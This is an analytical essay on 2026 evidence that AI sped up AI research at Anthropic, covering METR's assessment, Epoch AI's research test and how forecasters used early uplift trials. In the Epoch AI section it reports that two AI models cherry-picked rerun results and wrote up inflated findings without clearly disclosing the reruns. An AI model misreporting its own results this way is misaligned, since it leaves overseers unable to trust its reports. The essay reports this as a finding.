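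The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR dated these models by the day most employees could use them. Release dates can distort the pace of progress. If a company finishes two models six months apart, but holds back the first for three months and the second for one, the releases are four months apart and progress looks 1.5 times as fast as it was.

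METR worked from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

### From test scores to a rate of progress

A single test can't track AI progress for long, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it. METR therefore used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A common formula for an index of this kind is

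expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting the formula to many models and tests at once puts them all on one scale, even if the oldest and newest models never took the same test.

The acceleration is the slope of the index after a chosen date divided by its slope before that date. METR compared the period since October 2025 with March 2024 to October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and put the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

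The ratio is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The data don't guarantee that it does, and whether it does depends on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed. Under other assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
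|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which assumptions to make and which models to include, so the overall range of 1.3 to 3 better summarizes what METR knows.

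METR gives two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make comparing its models with theirs misleading. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

Saturated benchmarks add to the problem. In the formula above, going from 97% to 98% on a test raises C by about as much as going from 50% to 60%, so a few lucky answers or flawed questions can change a strong model's C considerably. If 3% of a test's answer key is wrong, real improvement in the best models may also not show up in their scores. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the newest models, which determine the recent slope, are the hardest to place on the scale.

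METR drew on more than the index to conclude that the pace of progress had doubled, and not everyone on the team agreed. There is decent evidence that progress accelerated, but much weaker evidence that its pace doubled.

### A steeper trend or a single jump

A model that is unusually good for its time can cause a one-time jump that looks like a lasting acceleration. Suppose a capability index normally rises 15 points a year, and one new model adds an extra 14. The index rises 29 points that year, almost twice the usual amount, but only 15 the next.

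Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could be such a model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it might have scored highly because it was unusually large, and that progress might slow again once computing power returned to its trend. Outsiders couldn't test this because they had no reliable figures for Anthropic's computing power. METR had such data and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

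After seeing newer unreleased models, METR also considered a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. But both could have happened. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the chart quite well. If so, 1.63 would be a better starting point than 1.9 for forecasting the next year.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. The slope for OpenAI's models doubled in a similar way in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI also found a clear acceleration around that time in several measures of AI capability. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so nostalgebraist asks whether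 Anthropic just got the same benefit later. Each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the industry's best models are not improving four times as fast as they did originally.

This explanation requires that Anthropic didn't scale up this kind of training until later in 2025, even though it had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February. That is quite possible, and METR believes that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. It is unclear whether those causes still explain the faster pace a year later.

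### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If progress ran at twice the earlier pace, and AI contributed 80% of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. The same calculation gives factors of 1.24 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's range for the overall pace.

METR's baseline period includes the months of the 2025 trial. A slowdown like the one in the trial would have changed overall AI progress by only about 3%, so it hardly affects the comparison.

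METR's central figure is higher than both estimates based on Anthropic's code output, but it concerns a later month with better models. Kwa's central estimate implied that AI made overall progress in the second quarter of 2026 about 1.4 times as fast, and Rush's assumptions implied 1.2 times. Kwa's estimate is well within METR's range and Rush's is just below it, so METR's figures don't show which was more accurate.

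The interviews suggest one way AI might have had such an effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. The 80% is a judgment by outsiders, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

METR's account of the causes is also hard to reconcile with the roughly linear progress that nostalgebraist describes in Anthropic's public models since the break. If AI's contribution grew from modest to dominant during that time, the index should have kept getting steeper unless another source of progress weakened. The gains from reasoning training may have started to shrink just as AI assistance became more useful. Or the slope may have increased gradually, but too little to detect with so few models. If neither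 happened, AI's share is probably smaller than 80%.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

METR saw evidence that might help to resolve this, but Anthropic redacted it. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public. METR writes that much of the removed information "had multiple plausible interpretations", and outsiders cannot check how METR chose between them.

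Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

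A dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much the wording can matter. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2.

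METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that describing this as roughly 2 would have been more informative than describing it as less than 2. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The disagreement matters because Anthropic treats a doubling as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The estimates are far too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's statement also compares its research with the same work done without AI, whereas METR's headline figure compares the pace with an earlier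 period and includes speedup from every cause. METR's 80% would put AI's own contribution slightly below 2 as well.

### Anthropic's own measures

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models.

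If Claude's share took no human time and people did the rest at their old speed, the same work would take 74% as long, an uplift of 1.35. The real uplift could be lower, because people still supervise Claude, or higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. The rise from February to August is better evidence that Anthropic is quickly handing work to Claude than of how much faster the work gets done.

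The figures for code are harder to compare because Anthropic and news reports describe them differently.

| Source | What it counts | Compared with | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Code merged per day by the typical engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 2024 | 8 times |
| Tom's Hardware, June 2026 | Code merged per quarter by the typical engineer | 2021–2025 | 8 times |
| Anthropic's securities filing, October 2026 | Code contributed per day per engineer, third quarter of 2026 | 2024 | Over 45 times |

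The different baselines explain little. Anthropic says output per engineer was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, so an average over those years is close to the 2024 level. Tom's Hardware includes 2025, which raises the baseline because output had begun to climb. If output in 2025 averaged 1.6 times the 2024 level, the five-year average would be 1.12 times that level, and eight times the average would be about 9 times the 2024 level.

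The filing's figure, which Infobae reported in October, covers a later quarter and may use a different kind of average. A "typical" engineer suggests a median, while code per engineer usually means total code divided by the number of people. Suppose nine engineers each produce 8 times as much code as before, and the tenth, by running many agents, produces 378 times as much. The median is 8 and the mean is 45. Anthropic's output probably grew a lot over the summer, but these two figures don't show that it grew more than fivefold in one quarter.

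Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". That applies even more to the figure of 45. Kwa's method for estimating researcher uplift from code output is also much less reliable at 45 than at 8.

Some of Anthropic's measures avoid the problem of counting lines of code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test, new models try to speed up a program for training AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These results are strong evidence that the tools have improved, but the second test has an easily measured goal, and making one program faster does not speed up all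 research by the same factor.

Staff estimates of their own productivity have also risen quickly:

- wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, cites an earlier Anthropic report on a new model in which heavy users gave a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3.
- In April 2026, staff reported a typical gain of 4 times with Mythos Preview.
- In informal Slack polls in October, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average.

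The rise from 2 to 12 reflects differences in who was asked and what they were asked, as well as better tools. METR considered the October polls, in which people voted with emoji, very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized a more formal survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

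An uplift of 12 could be compatible with a doubling of overall progress, but the misjudgments in the 2025 trial make the size of the change less believable than its direction. Tests of the models also suggest a change in that direction.

### Epoch AI's test of independent research

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a useful research idea without human help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the test, called InnovationEval, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had to develop a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and no internet access.

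Two AI models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the paper describing this method.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from selecting lucky results. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

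Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had rerun nearly identical training runs and picked good scores, even though they had acknowledged in their notes that this would inflate the results. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average score about 1.5 points above a typical run. Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

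Newer models also fell short. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were probably trained on the human paper, and Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the paper's method. Fable 5.1 tried the method too, but abandoned it after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper's text, and the model still did not match the original result. The models therefore had trouble making a good idea work, as well as coming up with one.

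AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar finding from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results.

### Why both findings can be true

Epoch AI tested whether AI can replace researchers on a whole project, whereas METR asked how fast a company progresses when researchers use AI. AI can speed up a project a great deal without being able to do it alone, for example when writing code takes most of the time and people still choose the idea and judge the results. METR reports that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

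Epoch AI's test was also hard, because it compared the AI models with a human success good enough to publish, whereas many human researchers' ideas fail. An average researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched that success either. The test covered only one invention, and Anthropic's employees can use models that the public cannot. Owen and Bye themselves call progress "exceptionally fast" and think that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

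The test casts doubt on how far METR's result extends beyond well-specified tasks. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has produced large gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use for choices such as which research direction to pursue. An index made of gradable tests could therefore rise twice as fast while research judgment improved much more slowly, and the doubling would then be real but cover less than the term "AI progress" suggests.

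Misleading results also limit how much AI can help. Suppose an agent reports ten improvements, only one of which is real, and a researcher needs half a day to check each. Checking all ten takes five days. If the researcher could have found an equally good improvement alone in ten days, the agent doubles the pace. If only one report in 20 is real, checking them takes ten days and the agent saves no time. A company could automate some of the checks, but only for results that a computer can verify.

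METR's and Epoch AI's findings differ more on what happens next. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Epoch AI's results point to a possible one, because people would still have to choose the experiments and check the conclusions. If models improve at these tasks as quickly as they did at coding, this limit may not last long. Otherwise, Anthropic could keep up its faster pace for a while without accelerating further.

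## Entering an early measurement into a forecast

Whether a forecaster was justified in becoming more skeptical in 2025 depends on how strongly the slowdown counted as evidence, given what people knew at the time. The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't prove that the forecaster reasoned badly, because a sound forecast can give a low probability to something that then happens.

### How far a slowdown should move the odds

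A slowdown raises the chance of later acceleration only if slowdowns are more common when acceleration follows than when it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let A mean that AI research later accelerates, and S that an early trial finds a slowdown. Then

P(A given S) = P(S given A) × P(A) / [P(S given A) × P(A) + P(S given not A) × P(not A)]

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a forecaster starts with a 50% chance of acceleration. The forecaster thinks a trial would find a slowdown 40% of the time if acceleration is coming, and 60% of the time if it isn't. After seeing a slowdown, the forecaster should give acceleration a probability of

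0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.40

Swapping the 0.4 and the 0.6 would raise the probability to 60%. Anyone who treats a slowdown as an adoption dip, and therefore as encouraging, is in effect making that swap, but earlier technologies provide no base rate to support it.

A forecaster who lowers the probability of acceleration after a slowdown must also raise it if a trial finds none. With the original numbers, finding no slowdown would have raised the probability from 50% to 60%. Someone who reads a slowdown as the start of a J-curve and a speedup as a good sign would raise the forecast whatever the trial found, but a trial can't be evidence for acceleration if every possible result counts in favor.

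An early slowdown is weaker evidence if the tool will soon be replaced. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a new tool takes over before the old one can affect AI research, whether or not acceleration follows. Suppose also that the old tool's faults don't help predict how the new one will perform, so in those cases the chance of a slowdown is 50% with or without later acceleration. The overall chance of a slowdown is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 48% if acceleration follows and 52% if it doesn't. Observing a slowdown therefore lowers the probability of acceleration only from 50% to 48%.

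The real figure in 2025 probably lay between 40% and 48% on this scale. Programmers' tools were changing within months, but a new model could share some of the old one's faults, such as failing to follow a project's unwritten rules. The trial also measured coding by people outside AI companies, which brings the two likelihoods closer together and so makes the result weaker evidence about AI research.

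### A growth rule that can't accept a slowdown

A forecast of when AI will transform research needs a current level of uplift and a rate of growth. In its second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, adopted a simple rule for both. It assumes that coding uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is coding uplift today, u(t) is coding uplift after t months, and d is the number of months that the excess over 1 takes to double. The third input is U, the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists, meaning that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The time until then is

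months = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u₀ − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, used a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. In the project's full model, the threshold is nearer 32, which would add about three and a half months, and the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more of the coding.

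The 2025 trial's uplift of 0.84 can't go into this rule, because its excess over 1 is −0.16 and a negative number has no logarithm. If applied anyway, the growth formula would double the loss to 0.32 after five months and bring programmers to a complete stop after about 13 months. Every value in the trial's confidence interval, 0.72 to 0.98, has the same problem.

Values just above 1 are allowed, but they delay the forecast a great deal.

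| Coding uplift today | Extra doublings compared with a start at 2 | Months until an Automated Coder, at 5 months per doubling | Delay at 5 months per doubling | Delay at 3.5 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 21 | None | None |
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 33 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 1.04 | 4.6 | 44 | 23 months | 16 months |
| 1 | No limit | Never | No limit | No limit |
| 0.84 | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

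The figures 1.04 and 1.2 come from METR's follow-up trial. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 "something like a lower bound", because selection effects probably hid part of the gain. But the new recruits' confidence interval, converted to uplift, runs from 0.92 to 1.18, so part of it can't be entered into the rule either. The rule is most sensitive to error in the range where the early measurements fall. Moving the starting point from 1.04 to 1.02 would add another five months, and no trial so far can measure uplift to within two percentage points.

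The rule breaks down below an uplift of 1 because uplift reflects the time a tool saves minus the time it wastes, and the tool doesn't change abruptly when the savings overtake the waste. In the earlier example of a tool that sometimes fails, the success rate could climb steadily through the break-even point of 42%, but the rule would be undefined before that point. For a tool that still slows people down, a forecaster should extrapolate its reliability and then convert the result to uplift.

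### The growth rate depends on self-reports

Kokotajlo's doubling time rests partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 with a model released in September 2025 and 4 with Mythos Preview seven months later. The excess over 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, a twelvefold increase, or one doubling every two months. Because Mythos Preview was unusually capable for its date, the project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

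The two surveys aren't closely comparable, because the September figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users and the April figure is a geometric mean.

The project acknowledged that staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that this would distort the growth rate only if the bias had increased. That is true if people exaggerate the excess over 1 by a constant factor. But the programmers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed itself, by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing both survey figures by 1.5 gives 0.83 and 2.7, and the excess then has no doubling time because it starts below zero. Dividing them by 1.2 gives 1.04 and 3.3, so the excess doubles almost six times in seven months.

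A constant bias of this kind makes the starting level look too high and growth look too slow. A forecaster who uses the trial to adjust self-reports downward should therefore expect a lower starting level and faster growth. Lowering the level but keeping the uncorrected growth rate makes the forecast too pessimistic.

### What forecasters did with the slowdown

Forecasters seldom gave the trial as a reason for changing their dates. The clearest exception is in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists past forecasts with reasons. In July 2025, when METR published the trial, Eli Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2031 to 2033. Lifland attributed the change to corrections to the project's model and to "downlift", a nickname for the trial's result. The list doesn't show how much of the two-year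 change came from each.

Kokotajlo also said when the trial came out that it had lengthened his timelines somewhat. His median went from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August, but the list doesn't mention the trial in explaining that change. It cites a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, whose own forecast had just lengthened.

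In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt explained lowering the probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. Greenblatt had thought that models might reach time horizons of eight hours by August 2025 if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but models had not reached that length. Greenblatt also discusses the lack of large jumps in capability, but does not mention the slowdown.

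The trial also did not appear in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR's August 2025 pilot survey of eight specialists and ten superforecasters. METR asked them how several hypothetical results would change the chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029. If AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, but the specialists' only from 20% to 20.5%. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, since many expected that to happen by 2027 anyway. With so few participants, these results are only rough guides, but they illustrate that expected news shouldn't change a forecast much.

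The largest published lengthening came in December 2025, when the project introduced a new model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model from April. With Lifland's inputs, the five-year difference came from:

- weaker effects of AI on research before coding is fully automated (two years);
- slower expected growth in computing power and staff (one year);
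- counting experiment compute as a separate input (one year);
- other revised inputs, mostly about time horizons (one year).

The project attributes the two years in the first item to changes in its own modeling. The old model had ignored the growing difficulty of discoveries and assumed too much uplift from partly automated coding. About half of the excess uplift was due to a bug. The trial appears only in a footnote, as evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The project also wrote that changes to the model had affected its views more than new evidence had.

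Others also used the trial to discount self-reports. In a discussion wunan started about Anthropic's late-2025 survey, one comment rejected a reported twofold speedup because of "the METR downlift study". Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, applied a similar discount to staff estimates of a twofold to fourfold speedup. METR also discounted self-reports in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, citing its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

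Forecasts shortened in 2026 for reasons mostly unrelated to uplift trials. In February, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that software forecasts from mid-January already felt "much too conservative". According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in time horizons, the quality of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Code's revenue. They didn't list METR's follow-up trial, which METR had published two months before the update.

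Greenblatt raised the estimated probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Greenblatt cited improved performance on very large programming tasks as a main reason in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

So the slowdown was a stated reason for one forecast change, Lifland's in July 2025, and for a remark by Kokotajlo. It may have influenced other forecasts without being mentioned in their explanations. For example, by mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping research when *AI 2027* came out, but it didn't say which evidence led to the change.

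### How the forecasts turned out

Most of the dates are still in the future, but Greenblatt also made predictions for 2026 that can be compared with later measurements. In late 2025, Greenblatt predicted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that AI would speed up research engineering at AI companies by a factor of 1.75 by the end of 2026, counting all of an engineer's work, including design and meetings.

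For comparison, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled implies a researcher uplift of about 4.2 in October 2026, if AI caused 80% of the increase and labor has a weight of 0.55. The low and high ends of METR's range imply uplifts of 1.75 and 9.

| Prediction | Expected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025: doubling of time horizons over the next two years | Every 170 days | About every 110 days, by METR's estimate of November 2026 |
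| Greenblatt, late 2025: speedup of research engineering by the end of 2026 | 1.75 | Researcher uplift of about 4 at Anthropic, but possibly 1.75 to 9 |
| Greenblatt, as reported by Mowshowitz: speedup of overall AI progress in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 | About 1.8 from AI at Anthropic, but possibly 1.24 to 2.6 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025: benchmark trends | More likely than not to slow within a year or two | No slowdown in time horizons so far |
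| METR's pilot survey: progress three times as fast over two years, before 2029 | 20% (specialists), 8% (superforecasters) | Undecided |

Every forecast that can be scored was too cautious, although Greenblatt's figure of 1.75 is still just possible. The survey question asks about a two-year period ending before 2029, which must begin by the end of 2026. If progress ran at twice the old pace in 2027, it would have to run at about four times the old pace in 2028 to average three times. The comparison is rough because the survey used 2018–2024 as its baseline, while METR used a later period for Anthropic.

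These errors can't have come mainly from taking the slowdown too seriously. Greenblatt's August forecast didn't mention the trial, and the prediction of 1.75 assumed that AI was already making engineers faster.

Part of the error came from underestimating how fast models would improve, but a larger part may have come from converting capability into speed. Greenblatt expected AI to complete nearly day-long engineering tasks inside AI companies by the end of 2026, and guessed that time horizons for such work were about half those on METR's tests. Public models reached 27 hours on those tests in November, and half of that is 13.5 hours, less than one doubling above an eight-hour day. METR's central estimate of uplift was about 4.2, compared with a forecast of 1.75. Since an uplift of 1 means no speedup, the gain was about 3.2 instead of 0.75, an error of two doublings.

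Greenblatt had also sketched a much faster timeline, to show what would have to happen if Anthropic was right to expect extremely powerful AI by early 2027. In that timeline, AI speeds up research engineers almost threefold in June 2026 and fivefold in September. METR's central estimate is closer to these figures than to 1.75. But the same timeline also has AI usually completing many-month tasks by September, far beyond the measured time horizons, and automating virtually all research engineering by December. Work at Anthropic seems to have sped up while AI was less capable than either timeline assumed.

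The growth rule was also too slow, at least with Kokotajlo's inputs. Even if the uplift of 2 described April 2026, the rule would give a coding uplift of only 3.3 in October. Coding uplift should be higher than the 4.2 for researchers' work as a whole, because AI helps most with coding.

In mid-2026, the project's forecasters judged that AI was advancing at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast and was five months ahead of the scenario. They called this "very unexpected". Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress among them, had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the project's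 forecasters now expect it in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development.

Mowshowitz argues that anyone who made a large update after the assessment had misjudged earlier evidence, because people inside AI companies had been describing such a speedup for months. This is partly right, since the trial had led forecasters to doubt those reports, but that doubt may still have been reasonable. Staff reported a fourfold gain in April, whereas METR's estimate is for October, when models were better, so it can't confirm the April figure.

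METR's review in May had criticized Anthropic's argument on different grounds, for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. Forecasts that focus on the date of full automation can miss this earlier period, which is when the acceleration at Anthropic occurred.

### Four ways to use an early result

A forecaster in mid-2025 could have ignored the trial, taken its measured uplift as the current level, treated that uplift as one point on a trend, or widened their forecast range because of it.

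There is a decent case for ignoring the trial. The tools were already out of date, and the participants didn't work at AI companies. One participant, who maintains the LessWrong website's code, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that models had become strikingly more capable since February. Forecasters who left the trial out still shortened their timelines quickly in 2026. But a forecaster who dismisses a randomized trial has to rely on expert opinion and users' impressions, both of which this trial had just shown to be badly wrong. It also becomes easy to dismiss results only when they are unwelcome.

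A forecast that uses 0.84 as the current level at least starts from a measurement. In spring 2025, it was the best available estimate for experienced programmers on mature projects, though it was less suitable for AI companies. Continuing to use it later would be a bigger mistake. A forecaster who still used 0.84 in late 2026 would have expected AI to slow overall progress by about 3%, when METR's central estimate was that AI had increased it by 80%.

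The trial is more useful when treated as one point on a trend. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wished for a good study of coding uplift every six months, which forecasters could then extrapolate. Estimating a slope takes at least two points, and the returning programmers in METR's follow-up provided the second point about eight months after the first. Their uplift was 1.22, which is 1.45 times the original 0.84.

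The logarithm of uplift itself can be extrapolated even when the early measurement is a slowdown. This gives an uplift of 1.22 × 1.45^(12/8), or about 2.1, a year after the follow-up. The growth rule, starting from 1.22 with a five-month doubling time, gives 2.2. The two forecasts then diverge, with the logarithmic trend taking five years from the follow-up to reach an uplift of 20 and the growth rule taking less than three.

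Two early measurements aren't enough to tell which curve is right, and the choice of curve changes the date by more than two years. The slope is also very uncertain. The rough range of 1.05 to 2.0 for the improvement between the trials would put uplift after another year anywhere from 1.3 to 3.5. The AI Futures Project suggests that a trend will probably last about as long as it has lasted so far, which here would justify forecasting less than a year ahead.

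The forecasting error in the 2025 trial is a reason to widen the range. Economists had expected an uplift of 1.64, almost twice the measured value. If experts can be wrong by a factor of two about tools that people already use, forecasts of future tools should allow for errors at least that large. The next error could also be an underestimate, as it apparently was in 2026. But a wide range doesn't replace a central estimate, and a slowdown alone is no reason to think that very fast acceleration has become more likely.

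The best approach in 2025 would have been to lower the estimate of current uplift somewhat, widen the range around it, and estimate growth from how fast the tools were improving. For example, a forecaster who thought that coding uplift at AI companies was 1.2 might have lowered that estimate to 1.1. If the gain above 1 doubles every five months, this change delays the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder by five months. Lowering the estimate to 1.04 would delay it by almost a year. Forecasting a delay of several years would require other evidence.

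### What should change the forecast next

Encouraging new measurements deserve the same caution as discouraging ones. Cotra calculates that simply extrapolating the acceleration at Anthropic leads to superintelligence within a year. That calculation assumes the acceleration will compound, and it starts from an estimate for one company that could plausibly be anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

The table lists observations that should move a forecast of faster AI research. The weights are judgments.

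| Observation | Direction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies complete more useful experiments per researcher, with the same computing power | Up | Strong, because it measures research output directly |
| AI matches people on open-ended research projects that last a month | Up | Moderate to strong; it more than doubled the superforecasters' median in METR's survey |
| People finish the same tasks much faster with each new model, in trials that few refuse to join | Up | Moderate, because coding is only part of research |
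| Staff report larger speedups, or engineers merge more code | Up | Weak without evidence of more finished work |
| AI passes a benchmark that forecasters already expected it to pass | Hardly any change | Weak |
| Time horizons go back to doubling every seven months | Down | Moderate |
| Uplift stays flat across two generations of models, and refusals to work without AI don't increase | Down | Strong for coding, moderate for research |
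| Anthropic's capability index returns to its earlier slope, while computing power grows as usual | Down | Strong |
| Current tools slow down engineers inside AI companies | Down | Strong |

The last row is close to a case that Greenblatt considered in late 2025. If AI still wasn't seriously speeding up engineers at AI companies near the end of 2026, or was even slowing them down, Greenblatt would have moved toward longer timelines. That result would have been much stronger evidence than the 2025 trial, because it would have covered the engineers whose productivity matters for the forecast, working with much better tools.

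Kokotajlo also named AI revenue as a signal. It would favor shorter timelines if it at least quadrupled in 2026, and longer ones if it at most doubled. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power companies reserve for customers.

Writing down such thresholds beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The forecaster doesn't have to expect good and bad news equally often. Greenblatt expected that the most likely outcome of 2026 would move the forecast slightly later, while a less likely one would move it much earlier. For example, if a forecast starts at 20%, a 75% chance of falling to 15% balances a 25% chance of rising to 35%.

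In April 2026, Redwood Research reported that Greenblatt's median wait for an Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3 if the speedup of Anthropic's staff were truly fourfold. METR's central estimate for October implies an uplift of about 4. Anyone who accepted both Greenblatt's rule and METR's estimate would expect an Automated Coder around early 2028. Someone who thought the true uplift might be closer to 2 would have reason to choose a later date, but still one earlier than the April forecast.
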